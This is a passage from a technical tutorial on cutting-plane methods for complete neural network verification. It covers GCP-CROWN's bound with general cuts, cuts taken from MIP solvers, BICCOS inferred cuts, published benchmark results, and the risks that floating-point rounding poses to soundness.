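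The plus sign would make the method unsound. For example, the constraint z1 + z2 ≥ 0 holds at every point of the relaxation, so it cannot improve any bound. In the general form it is −z1 − z2 ≤ 0, with β·Q = −β for each neuron. At β = 1, the correct rule gives π = 0.75 and B = −2, a valid but loose bound. The plus sign gives π = 0.25 and B = 1, which is above the true minimum of 0.5. With the constant 1.7 from Section 2, for which the property is false, the misprinted rule would give a bound of 0.2 and wrongly verify the property.

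The 2022 paper also has a problem in its input term, which it gives as −ε·‖ν^(1)·W^(1)·x0‖₁, with the centre inside the norm and no separate centre term. Taken literally, this is 0 for any box centred at the origin. The example uses such a box, so its bound without cuts would be 0.5 instead of −0.5. Zhou and colleagues print the two separate terms that appear in B above, but they write x where the formula needs the centre x0.

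Their version has its own misprint, a plus sign before the term α·[ν̂]−. The sign must be a minus, because an earlier line in their derivation has ν = π − τ − β·H, and τ becomes α·[ν̂]−. With a plus, the rule would replace h with −α·a as a lower bound, which is invalid because −α·a is positive for negative a, while h is 0.

### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Suppose the multipliers have arbitrary fixed values, with all except ν non-negative. At any point that satisfies the constraints and the cuts, every term added to f is then at most 0, so the Lagrangian is at most f. Minimising the Lagrangian over a larger set of points can only lower the result, which is therefore still a valid lower bound on f at the points that satisfy the constraints and the cuts. The multipliers don't need to be optimal for this to hold, so the verifier can stop optimising them at any step, as with α-CROWN.

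The limits on the parameters keep the multipliers non-negative. When α is between 0 and 1, τ and μ are non-negative, and when π is between 0 and [ν̂]+, so are π and γ. If α were 1.2 on a neuron with a positive coefficient on h, μ would be negative and the term −μ·h would be positive for any positive h, so the bound could exceed f.

The inequalities still need the justification described in Section 2, since the multipliers only set each cut's weight. If the cuts rule out every point, as the three leaf cuts z1 ≥ 1, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z2 ≥ z1 do, B can grow without limit. With multipliers 2t, t and t, the cuts' indicator terms cancel, leaving B = −0.5 + t, so any t of at least 0.5 completes the proof.

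### Finding good multipliers

The backward pass consists of sums, products and clipping, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of B with respect to every α and β. The verifier takes a gradient ascent step, moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value, and recomputes the bound.

For a single cut, the slope is the amount by which the current relaxed minimiser violates the cut. In the first calculation of this section, the minimiser has h1 + h2 = 3 when β is below 1. This exceeds the limit of 2 by 1, so the slope is 1. When β is above 1, both post-activations are 0 at the minimiser. Their sum is 2 below the limit, so the slope is −2. Gradient ascent therefore increases the multiplier of a cut that the current solution violates and decreases the multiplier of a cut with slack. A cut that does not help can end up with a multiplier of 0.

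Verifiers do not usually run the ascent until it converges. On one set of benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues ran 20 iterations of the Adam optimizer per bound, with step sizes of 0.1 for α and 0.02 for the multipliers, both shrinking by 2% per iteration. Starting from β = 0, the same settings would bring the example's multiplier to about 0.33 and its bound to about −0.17, so 20 iterations would not prove the property even though the cut is strong enough to prove it. A cut may therefore fail to help either because the relaxation is still too weak or because the ascent has not yet found a good multiplier. The example's scale is arbitrary, so it doesn't reliably show how close the ascent gets on a trained network.

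Gradient steps can be avoided in the simpler problem of bounding a linear function over a box with additional linear constraints. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, solves this problem to tighten l and u for neurons inside the network. With the multipliers fixed, each input again goes to one end of its range. The resulting bound is concave and piecewise linear in each multiplier, so its maximum is at a breakpoint, as at β = 1 in the example. The method uses these breakpoints to find the best value of one multiplier at a time while the others stay fixed. *GEAR* (2026), which describes a GPU solver for general nonlinear optimisation, uses the same procedure but switches to gradient steps when there are many constraints.

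GCP-CROWN's bound is harder to treat this way. A multiplier on a cut in a late layer changes ν in that layer and in all earlier layers. In the earlier layers, it may also change the sign of some ν̂, which switches a neuron from its upper line to its lower one.

### Earlier methods as special cases

Without any cuts, the formula for π becomes u·[ν̂]+/(u − l), with r = l·π. These are the slope and offset of the triangle's upper line, multiplied by the size of the coefficient on h. This gives the bound that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had already derived from the dual of the triangle relaxation. They fixed the lower slope α at u/(u − l), while α-CROWN optimises it.

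β-CROWN corresponds to cuts on single pre-activations. If a split makes a neuron active, the verifier treats the neuron as stable and adds the constraint −a ≤ 0, so H = −1 and the backward rule gives ν = s + β. Since −ν is the coefficient of a, this adds −β·a to the expression, which is exactly β-CROWN's term. A split to inactive adds a ≤ 0, with H = 1 and ν = −β, for a term of +β·a.

The variant f′ = 2.5 + h1 − h2, with neuron 1 active and β = 1, confirms this. For neuron 1, s = −1, so ν is 0 and the neuron drops out of the expression. For neuron 2, ν is 0.5 and r is −1. The bound is 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, as β-CROWN gave in Section 1.

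Branch and bound applies the split constraints and the cuts together, each with its own multipliers. The original theorem does not cover cuts containing an indicator that branching has already fixed. Zhou and colleagues extend it to treat such indicators as constants, and the extended rule reduces to β-CROWN when there are no cuts.

### Where the bound can miss the exact optimum

For general cuts, GCP-CROWN lacks β-CROWN's guarantee of matching the linear program when l and u are fixed. By strong duality, some choice of the multipliers reaches the optimum, but the closed form for π and γ may exclude it.

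According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason the closed form may be suboptimal is that it picks π to maximise a single neuron's own contribution, l·π plus the z term. But π is also part of ν, which affects every earlier layer, so a value slightly worse for the neuron could be better for the total. They accept the possible loss to keep the backward pass simpler, and note that a verifier could recover the exact optimum by optimising π and γ as well.

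The method also assumes that the optimum never depends on an upper and a lower constraint of the same neuron at once. This is reasonable for the triangle alone, because its upper line meets the lower ones only at a = l and a = u. Zhang and colleagues regard an optimum at one of these corners as a rare coincidence, which slightly loosening l or u avoids. A cut on an indicator can make the assumption less reasonable, because it can push the constraint h ≤ u·z down until it meets the lower constraints between l and u.

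Neuron 4 from Section 2, with a4 = x1 − 0.5 and weight 0 in f, gives a small example. Suppose the verifier has proved the case with neuron 4 active and adds the cut z4 ≤ 0. In the linear program, h4 ≤ 0.5·z4 then forces h4 to 0, and h4 ≥ a4 forces a4 ≤ 0, so x1 ≤ 0.5. Since the triangles for neurons 1 and 2 give f ≥ 0.5 − x1, the minimum rises to 0, which is enough for a proof. GCP-CROWN's bound, however, stays at −0.5 for every β. Because h4 has no weight in f, ν̂ is 0 and the rule sets all four of the neuron's multipliers to 0, so the cut does not change the coefficients of the inputs. The exact dual solution has γ = τ = 1, with one multiplier on an upper constraint and the other on a lower one. The gap remains when u is loosened from 0.5 to 1, so it does not arise only at a corner of the triangle.

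*GEAR* describes a similar gap outside neural networks. A linear program simultaneously uses all the planes that bound a product of two variables, while a backward pass uses one plane for each term, chosen by the sign of the term's coefficient.

A verifier can easily recover the missing bound in this example. Since a4 ≤ h4 ≤ 0.5·z4, the cut z4 ≤ 0 implies a4 ≤ 0, which the verifier can add as a separate cut through H. With β = 1 on that cut, the backward pass gives f ≥ 0.5 − x1 + (x1 − 0.5) = 0. More generally, if all the indicators in a cut have positive coefficients, replacing each z with a/u gives an inequality that follows from the encoding and the cut. This inequality can be weaker than the original cut, so the verifier would have to keep both and optimise a multiplier for each.

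## Taking cuts from a mixed-integer solver

GCP-CROWN can use any linear inequality as a cut, but it has no way of finding one. General MIP solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi generate cuts for almost every problem they solve. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a solver could quickly prove some properties on which the best verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without branching. Their verifier takes only the cuts from the solver and does the bounding and branching itself.

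### Deriving a cut from two cases

A solver first solves the relaxation. If some indicators are fractional in the solution, it looks for inequalities that the solution violates but that hold whenever the indicators are 0 or 1. It adds them, solves the relaxation again, and usually repeats this for several rounds before branching.

In the example, the relaxed optimum at (1, 0) has h1 = h2 = 1.5 and both indicators at 0.75. Take the two phases of neuron 1 in turn, leaving neuron 2 relaxed:

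- If neuron 1 is inactive, h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ 2, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2.
- If neuron 1 is active, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The sum is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 3.

One inequality covers both cases:

h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z1.

An inequality obtained this way is a split cut. It is a classical cut, because the real network always has z1 = 0 or z1 = 1. The relaxed optimum violates it, since h1 + h2 is 3 there and the cut allows at most 2.75.

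This cut alone does not raise the bound. The optimum moves to the corner (1, 1), where z1 = 1, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and f is still −0.5. The same argument applied to neuron 2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z2, which the new optimum violates because z2 can be at most 0.5 there. With both cuts, the optimum is h1 = h2 = 1.4 with both indicators at 0.8, so the root bound rises from −0.5 to −0.3.

Splitting neuron 1 would have left the active subproblem with a bound of −0.5. The cuts come from the same kind of case analysis, but the relaxation can apply the results for both neurons at once.

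The cuts also help after a split. At node 3, where neuron 1 is active, the first cut adds nothing because the sum is already at most 3. The second still limits the sum to 2 + z2, while the encoding limits it to a1 + a2 + 2(1 − z2), which is at most 4 − 2·z2. These limits are equal at z2 = 2/3, so the sum is at most 8/3 and the bound rises from −0.5 to about −0.17. GCP-CROWN reaches the bounds at the root and node 3 exactly, with a multiplier of 0.4 on each cut at the root and 2/3 on the second cut at node 3.

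Node 3 still needs a split, so the first round of cuts does not shrink the tree. A second round starts from a tighter relaxation. The active case now gives h1 + h2 ≤ 8/3 instead of 3, so the indicator's coefficient drops from 1 to 2/3.

| Round | Cuts, for each neuron's z | Root bound | Bound at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z | −0.3 | −0.17 |
| 2 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (2/3)·z | −0.07 | 0 |
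| 3 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (1/2)·z | 0.06 | 0.1 |

After two rounds, node 3 closes without a further split and the tree has three nodes. After three rounds, the root closes. On real problems, solvers limit the number of rounds because each added cut makes the relaxation slower to solve and later rounds often gain little.

### Gomory, rounding and implied-bound cuts

Solving two linear programs for each fractional indicator would be slow, so solvers mostly rely on formulas that produce such cuts directly. Mixed-integer rounding is one of them. For the example, it starts from two inequalities that the relaxed encoding already implies:

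h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + 2·z1,  h1 + h2 ≤ 5 − 2·z1.

Let t be the slack in the first one, t = 2 + 2·z1 − h1 − h2, which is never negative. The second then becomes

z1 ≤ 0.75 + t/4.

If t is 0, z1 can be at most 0.75, and since z1 must be an integer, it has to be 0. Rounding therefore lowers the constant from 0.75 to 0 and, to compensate, raises the coefficient of t from 1/4 to 1, which gives z1 ≤ t. This holds in both phases. For z1 = 0 it only requires t ≥ 0, and for z1 = 1 the inequality before rounding already requires t ≥ 1. Substituting the definition of t gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z1, which is the split cut again. In general, if an integer z satisfies z ≤ b + s with s ≥ 0, and φ is the fractional part of b, then z ≤ ⌊b⌋ + s/(1 − φ).

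Gomory's mixed-integer cuts apply the same rounding to equations from the simplex method. When the method finishes, it expresses each fractional indicator as a constant plus multiples of variables that are at one of their limits. If these variables are measured from those limits, they are all 0 at the current optimum, so the constant is the indicator's fractional value. Rounding this equation always gives an inequality that the current optimum violates. Mixed-integer rounding cuts start from combinations of constraints that the solver chooses heuristically, and they may not exclude the optimum.

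An implied-bound cut records that fixing an indicator limits another variable. Neurons 4 and 5 from Section 2, with a4 = x1 − 0.5 and a5 = −x1 − 0.5, give a simple one. If neuron 4 is active, neuron 5 must be inactive, so h5 is 0. Otherwise h5 can be as large as 0.5. Hence

h5 ≤ 0.5·(1 − z4).

Solvers also look for clique cuts, which allow at most one indicator in a group to be 1. The dependency cut z4 + z5 ≤ 1 is a clique cut on two indicators.

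*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the relaxed encoding of a single ReLU with fixed l and u is already as tight as possible. None of these methods can tighten it further, so a useful cut has to involve the neuron's inputs or other neurons.

### Running the solver beside the verifier

Gurobi usually outperforms other MIP solvers on verification problems, but it cannot export its cuts, so Zhang and colleagues took the cuts from CPLEX. They disabled all branching so that CPLEX works only on the root problem and uses its running time to find cuts, which are global.

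The solver runs on the CPU while bound propagation runs on the GPU:

1. A separate process encodes the verification problem as a MIP and starts one solver for each rival label.
2. The main process begins branch and bound immediately, without waiting for cuts.
3. In each iteration, it asks the solver processes for new cuts and adds any it receives to the matrices H, G and Q. Later bounds use them.

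Until the first cuts arrive, the verifier runs β-CROWN, so it remains complete even if it never receives any. However, its soundness depends on CPLEX, which computes in floating-point arithmetic and could in principle produce a slightly wrong cut.

Most verifiers take the subproblems with the lowest bounds first. When more subproblems are waiting than fit in one GPU batch, GCP-CROWN instead takes those with the highest bounds, because they need few cuts or none. Splitting the hardest subproblems early, while the cuts are still weak, would leave more subproblems to process later. GCP-CROWN also starts with the rival label that is easiest to rule out, which gives the solver more time on the harder labels.

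### Results from 2022

The oval20 benchmark has 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300.

| Network | Verifier | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | β-CROWN | 118.23 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Base | GCP-CROWN | 4.07 s | 2,581 | 0% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78.32 s | 116,913 | 2% |
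| Wide | GCP-CROWN | 3.02 s | 2,095 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.69 s | 41 | 0% |
| Deep | GCP-CROWN | 3.87 s | 111 | 0% |

The average times make the typical speedup on the Base network look larger than it is. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so β-CROWN's three timeouts contribute 108 seconds to its 118-second average. On the other 97 properties it averaged about 10.5 seconds. GCP-CROWN averaged 4.07 seconds over all 100, including the three that β-CROWN could not solve, so it was probably between two and three times as fast on the rest. The β-CROWN figures also match those Wang and colleagues published in 2021, so the two methods may have been timed on different machines.

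The number of branches on the Base network fell by a factor of about 80. The three hard properties probably account for much of this drop too, since β-CROWN kept branching on each of them for an hour. On the Deep network, GCP-CROWN needed more branches than β-CROWN but less time. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

They also tested Gurobi as a complete solver, giving it tight values of l and u from α-CROWN. On the Base network it averaged 335.5 seconds and 8,523 branches, and it timed out 3% of the time. It needed far fewer branches than β-CROWN, but each one took much longer.

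The oval21 benchmark is harder. Attacks had found no counterexample for 27 of its 30 instances, so a verifier could prove at most 27. The results table lists 23 instances as verified by GCP-CROWN, but the paper's text gives 22. The table is probably right, because it also gives a timeout rate of 13.33%, or 4 of the 30, and 23 plus 4 is 27. The best entrants in the 2021 competition had verified 11, but they ran on the competition's hardware. Since then, Gurobi with α-CROWN's bounds had verified 15, and a July 2022 version of Venus, which uses dependency cuts, had verified 17.

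On cifar10-resnet, a set of 72 properties of residual networks, GCP-CROWN verified 63. The best 2021 entrant, α,β-CROWN, verified 58, and Gurobi with α-CROWN's bounds verified 46. The cuts appear useful even on networks where a complete solver is no longer competitive.

Zhou and colleagues later reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN with the same branching rule, which gives a cleaner measurement of the effect of the cuts. On the 30 oval21 instances from the 2022 competition, β-CROWN verified 20 and GCP-CROWN verified 25. The average time rose from 23 to 32 seconds with the cuts.

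On seven other image classifiers, with 200 images each, the 2022 paper reports gains of 1.5 to 6 percentage points over β-CROWN. In the rerun by Zhou and colleagues, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points (one image) to a gain of 5 points. Solver cuts helped on most of these networks, but by much less than the oval20 averages might suggest.

### The cuts for 39 hard properties

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at the cuts CPLEX produced for oval21. Its 30 instances have nine rival labels each, which gives 270 properties to prove. Fast incomplete methods such as α-CROWN proved all but 39, which needed branching, cuts or both.

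The verifier used between 318 and 4,162 cuts on each of these, and 1,683 on average. Without branching or cuts, the average lower bound was −2.54. The cuts raised it by 0.51 on average, with gains ranging from 0.04 to 1.54. With the cuts, the verifier proved 4 of the 39 properties without branching.

An average gain of 0.51 in the root bound closes only about a fifth of the distance to 0. The same cuts also apply in every subproblem, where they may gain more, and this could help explain the additional instances verified. In the example, the first round of cuts gains 0.2 at the root and 0.33 at node 3. The case study does not report how much the cuts gained deeper in the tree, which would be more useful than the gain at the root.

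The solver produced 65,647 cuts in total. Zhang and colleagues counted which variables appear in them:

| Cuts that include | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| variables from several layers | 65,301 | 99.5% |
| an indicator z | 65,647 | 100% |
| a network input | 65,197 | 99.3% |
| a post-activation h | 51,617 | 79% |
| a pre-activation a | 23,600 | 36% |

Since every cut contains an indicator, β-CROWN could not have used any of them in their original form. A method that allowed indicators but restricted each cut to one layer could have used only 346. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cuts within a single layer are not optimal in general. The counts support this only indirectly, since they show which cuts the solver produces, not how much each kind raises the bound. A solver that freely combines constraints would produce mostly multi-layer inequalities whether or not the extra layers helped.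 The counts also do not separate Gomory cuts from rounding or implied-bound cuts, so it is unclear which family contributes most.

### Why large networks get no cuts

The approach stops working when the network is too large for the solver. Zhou and colleagues note that the MIP grows with the network and that the solver may not return any cuts before the timeout. Disabling branching does not solve this. Gomory cuts, for instance, require an optimal solution of the relaxation, so the solver must first finish at least one large linear program on the CPU.

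The oval20 Base network has about 106,000 parameters. CPLEX's cuts still helped on one of the seven classifiers mentioned above, which has about 2.1 million. Zhou and colleagues then tested networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On the 2024 competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN each verified 119 properties. On its TinyImageNet benchmark, β-CROWN verified 135 and GCP-CROWN verified 134.

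One would expect nearly equal results if few or no useful cuts arrived. GCP-CROWN was also slower, averaging 19.3 seconds against 15.5 on CIFAR-100 and 31.6 against 28.9 on TinyImageNet. These timings suggest a modest slowdown in practice, although Zhang and colleagues had argued that a slow solver would never affect the verifier's original performance because the two run in parallel on different hardware.

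### Other ways to generate cuts

On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues listed faster cut generators specialised for neural networks as future work. Some recent methods generate cuts without a general solver, and others make the solver's problem smaller.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate multi-neuron constraints for only a few neurons. Their method, PMNR, uses a branching heuristic to choose two or three neurons in one layer. It then fixes the left-hand side of an inequality, bounds it separately for every combination of the chosen neurons' phases, and keeps the weakest bound. The resulting inequality resembles a split cut, but it accounts for several neurons together, and its right-hand side is a constant instead of depending on z.

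PMNR subtracts a multiple of each pre-activation from its post-activation. For the example, the triangle's slope of 1/2 gives the left-hand side

h1 + h2 − (a1 + a2)/2 = h1 + h2 − x1.

Depending on the phases, h1 + h2 − x1 equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1, so it is at most 1. This gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, the joint constraint from Section 2.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group, because there are more phase combinations and more sign patterns to try. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three neurons. They run the method once, before branching, inside the existing verifier Marabou. On 344 robustness queries for small digit classifiers, this version solved 301 and the original Marabou solved 202. A variant that generated constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time,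 although on one network it solved all 36 queries and the selective version solved 29. The networks use leaky ReLUs or mix ReLUs with other functions, so the results may not hold for plain ReLU networks. PMNR still uses Gurobi to turn its constraints into tighter bounds on each neuron, which may limit it on large networks.

Another option is to give the solver fewer indicators. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some neurons in the last hidden layer need none. If a post-activation h has a positive weight in f, minimising f already pushes h down to max(a, 0), so the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a are enough. In the variant f′ = 2.5 + h1 − h2, neuron 1 needs no indicator but neuron 2 does. This removes about half the indicators in that layer when positive and negative weights are balanced, and it reduced a standard MIP verifier's time by up to 34.4%. Earlier layers still need an indicator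 for every unstable neuron, so the encoding alone is unlikely to make networks with tens of millions of parameters manageable.

A verifier can also generate cuts from phase patterns it has already tested. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), the verifier solves a master problem to get a complete pattern of phases, then checks whether any input produces it. If none does, it adds cuts derived from the contradiction. If some input does, it evaluates the pattern once and, unless it finds a counterexample, adds a "no-good" cut that forbids exactly that pattern. Because the pattern covers all the neurons, this cut excludes only one of the 2^U combinations and removes very little of the search.

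## Turning verified subproblems into cuts

Branch and bound usually verifies a subproblem after fixing the phases of only k of the U unstable neurons, so one cut inferred from it can exclude all 2^(U−k) activation patterns that contain those k phases. Zhou and colleagues introduced BICCOS (Branch-and-bound Inferred Cuts with COnstraint Strengthening) in 2024, which builds its cuts this way and needs no MIP solver. In their tests on networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, the MIP solver CPLEX could not solve even the first relaxation within 200 seconds.

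### The inferred cut

Suppose the verifier has proved f ≥ 0 with the neurons in a set Z+ fixed as active and those in a set Z− fixed as inactive. The number of these phases that another pattern shares is

Σ_{i in Z+} z_i + Σ_{i in Z−} (1 − z_i).

With integer indicators, every term is 0 or 1. Writing |Z+| for the number of neurons in Z+, the total reaches |Z+| + |Z−| only if every phase matches. For any other pattern it is at most |Z+| + |Z−| − 1. Imposing this limit and cancelling |Z−| gives the inferred cut:

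Σ_{i in Z+} z_i − Σ_{i in Z−} z_i ≤ |Z+| − 1.

No counterexample violates the cut, because an input whose phases all match lies in the verified subdomain, where f ≥ 0. When a pre-activation a is exactly 0, the encoding allows either value of z, but both sides of a split include a = 0, so the verified subproblem covers that input too.

If the verified subproblem has neurons 1 and 3 inactive, Z+ is empty and the cut is −z1 − z3 ≤ −1, or z1 + z3 ≥ 1. The three verified leaves of the example's search tree give these cuts:

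| Node | Fixed phases | Inferred cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 inactive | z1 ≥ 1 |
| 4 | 1 active, 2 active | z1 + z2 ≤ 1 |
| 5 | 1 active, 2 inactive | z1 − z2 ≤ 0 |

A cut also removes a fractional point from the relaxation when the distances between the point's indicators and the verified phases add up to less than 1. The root's relaxed optimum has z1 = z2 = 0.75. Its distance from node 4's phases is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so node 4's cut removes it. Its distance from node 5's phases is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which node 5's cut just allows. A cut on 20 neurons removes a point only if the average distance per neuron is below 0.05, so cuts on many neurons rarely exclude much of the relaxation.

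### Why the cut does nothing in its own tree

Adding these cuts to the tree that produced them has no effect. Let V be the verified node and N any node that is still open. The search has split neither node, so neither is an ancestor of the other, and their paths from the root separate at some neuron k that is active at one node and inactive at the other.

- If k is inactive at V, it belongs to Z−, and z_k = 1 at N. The sum over Z+ is at most |Z+| and the sum over Z− is at least 1, so the left-hand side is at most |Z+| − 1.
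- If k is active at V, it belongs to Z+, and z_k = 0 at N. The sum over Z+ is then at most |Z+| − 1, and subtracting the sum over Z− cannot increase it.

The inequality already holds at N in both cases, whatever values from 0 to 1 the other indicators take. It therefore removes nothing from N's relaxation and cannot raise its minimum. N's descendants inherit its value of z_k, so the cut does not help them either. Adding cuts from hundreds of leaves makes no difference, because each one is redundant.

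*BICCOS*, the slides for a paper by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, makes the same point about z1 + z3 ≥ 1: every other subproblem in the tree already has z1 = 1 or z3 = 1.

The proof depends on neuron k appearing in the cut, so dropping that neuron can make the cut useful. Take the extended network from Section 1, where neuron 3 is unstable but has weight 0 in f. Suppose the search splits neuron 3 first and then, in the half where it is inactive, verifies the case with neuron 1 inactive. The inferred cut is z1 + z3 ≥ 1, which allows any z1 in the other half, where z3 = 1. But the verification of this case does not depend on neuron 3, so the cut can be shortened to z1 ≥ 1. The search then doesn't have to split neuron 1 in the other half, which reduces that half from five nodes to three and the whole tree from eleven to nine.

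Dropping a neuron from a cut can help only at nodes whose paths diverged from the verified node's path at that neuron. Dropping the first split is therefore the most useful, because the cut can then apply in the other half of the tree. Before dropping a neuron, the verifier must check that the subproblem is still verified without fixing that neuron's phase.

The cut can also help in a tree with different splits. Node 4's cut, z1 + z2 ≤ 1, is useless at nodes 2 and 5, but at the root of a new tree, where no phase is fixed, it raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5 (Section 3), which completes the proof. BICCOS both shortens its cuts and shares them among several trees.

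The new tree may belong to a later verification problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proves that a conflict clause, the logical form of an inferred cut, remains valid when the new problem only narrows the old one. For example, the clause remains valid if the input box shrinks, because any part of a region without counterexamples also has none.

### Indicators that branching has fixed

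Many cuts contain an indicator z whose value branching has already fixed. The corresponding neuron behaves linearly, like a stable one, but its z still appears in the cuts as a constant. GCP-CROWN's original theorem does not cover this case.

The verifier could substitute the constants into every cut. But the subproblems in a GPU batch have different splits, so each would need its own copy of the cuts, which Zhou and colleagues consider too costly. Their Theorem 3.2 leaves the cuts unchanged and adds two rules to the backward pass. In the notation of Section 3, they are:

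- For a neuron fixed as active, ν = s − β·(H + G) + μ and r = β·Q.
- For a neuron fixed as inactive, ν = −β·H − τ and r = 0.

The non-negative multipliers μ and τ come from the encoding. If a neuron is active, h = a, so the constraint h ≥ 0 becomes a ≥ 0 and keeps its multiplier μ. If it is inactive, h = 0, so h ≥ a becomes a ≤ 0 and keeps its multiplier τ. The neuron's other constraints are redundant, so their multipliers disappear. In effect, μ and τ are β-CROWN's split multipliers.

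The values of r come from the cuts' indicator term, β·Q·z. For an unfixed neuron, the bound has to minimise over z between 0 and 1. For a fixed neuron, z is known, so the term is β·Q when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0.

All subproblems can therefore use the same H, G, Q and d. They differ only in their fixed phases and multiplier values. The shared list can also contain MIP cuts, and BICCOS combines both kinds on networks small enough for a solver to handle.

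Suppose a new tree fixes neuron 1 as active and includes the cut z1 + z2 ≤ 1. The right-hand side of the cut contributes −β to the bound and neuron 1 contributes r = β, so the two terms cancel and the cut acts as z2 ≤ 0. With μ = 0, the bound is −0.5 + β/2 for β up to 2, so it reaches 0.5 at β = 2 and verifies the subproblem. If neuron 1 is inactive instead, its r is 0 and the cut becomes z2 ≤ 1, which adds no information.

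### What happens if the indicator term is missing

Leaving out r for a fixed neuron can make the bound unsound. For example, the output f″ = 1.5 − h1 on the same two inputs is 1.5 when neuron 1 is inactive, so the verifier correctly infers z1 ≥ 1. When neuron 1 is active, f″ falls to −0.5 at (1, 1), so that input is a real counterexample.

In the general form, the cut is −z1 ≤ −1, so Q = −1 and d = −1. In the subproblem with neuron 1 active, −β·d contributes +β and r contributes −β. These cancel, so the bound stays at −0.5 for every β, as it should.

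If an implementation treats neuron 1 as an ordinary stable neuron and omits its indicator, the cut becomes 0 ≤ −1 and the bound becomes −0.5 + β. Any β of at least 0.5 would then falsely verify a subproblem that contains a counterexample. Since β has no upper limit, the same omission would verify any property in a subproblem with neuron 1 active.

The direction of the error depends on the sign of Q. For z1 + z2 ≤ 1, omitting neuron 1's term makes the bound too low, which is safe but loses the benefit of the cut. Omitting a term with a negative coefficient can make the bound too high, which is unsound. An inferred cut has negative coefficients for every neuron in Z−, and MIP cuts can have them too, as z1 does in h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z1 when moved to the left side.

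Zhou and colleagues warn that the original formulation could produce incorrect results when branching has fixed some indicators. The problem is in the formula itself, and they do not report a verifier that gave a wrong answer because of it.

### When the verifier is wrong about a subproblem

In ordinary branch and bound, a wrongly verified subproblem causes the verifier to miss only counterexamples in that subdomain. The unshortened cut adds no risk in the same tree, because it excludes nothing that another open node contains. A shortened cut, or one carried to another tree, can exclude parts of other branches. If it is wrong, it can remove a counterexample that the search would have found there. BICCOS also uses its existing cuts when it checks a shortened one, so one wrong cut may lead it to accept others.

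Small rounding errors do not build up along such a chain, though. Suppose that no computed bound is more than δ too high. Then every input that the first cut removes has f ≥ −δ. A later cut may rely on earlier ones, but every input it removes also has f ≥ −δ. If the input satisfies the earlier cuts, the new bound guarantees this, and if it violates one of them, that cut had already removed it. The finished proof therefore shows that f is at least −δ everywhere. A verifier that required every bound to be at least δ, not just 0, would be fully sound.

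Finding a reliable δ is harder. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that floating-point results depend on the precision and on the order of operations. GPU verifiers often work at low precision. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

Large multipliers are a particular risk because they can cause large rounding errors. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If β were 100 million for the cut z1 ≥ 1 in the last example, adding β to −0.5 would give exactly 100 million, and subtracting β again would leave 0 instead of −0.5. The bound would pass the test even with the formula implemented correctly. Gradient ascent should not raise β that far here, because the correct bound does not depend on it. In contradictory subproblems, however, the bound keeps rising with the multipliers, so they can become large.

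Most of the evidence on wrong proofs concerns verifiers in general. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, cites two studies that found some complete verifiers unsound in floating-point arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents techniques that efficiently find inputs exposing such errors in two verifiers. This work predates BICCOS, so it does not test inferred cuts.

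In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested more recent verifiers, including the 2024 competition version of α,β-CROWN. They trained small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong adversarial attacks failed to find. Of these, 137 were in plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks, and no verifier wrongly returned "verified" on any of them. This is only weak evidence that inferred cuts are safe, because the paper does not report whether α,β-CROWN used cuts.

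The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both claimed false proofs on networks with average pooling because of a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. The library assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width, and gave unsound bounds without warning when it didn't. The developers have since fixed the bug. Such a bug can shift a bound by much more than rounding does, so a small safety margin may not compensate for it, and any cut inferred from the bound could be wrong.

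None of these studies reports a false proof caused by an inferred cut, and the BICCOS paper does not analyse rounding error. Competition results are not a strict test for false proofs either, because under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a claimed proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample that is valid without any numerical tolerance.

Proof certificates would be a stronger safeguard. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) generates them for verifiers based on the simplex method, and recommends them especially for verifiers that use floating-point arithmetic. *PICID* (2025) attaches a minimised proof to each conflict clause it learns. Something similar should be possible for inferred cuts, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. A verifier could store the final multipliers with each cut, and a separate program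 could recompute the bound once in exact arithmetic and check every earlier cut that the bound relied on, which would also be necessary.

### No-goods and canonical cuts

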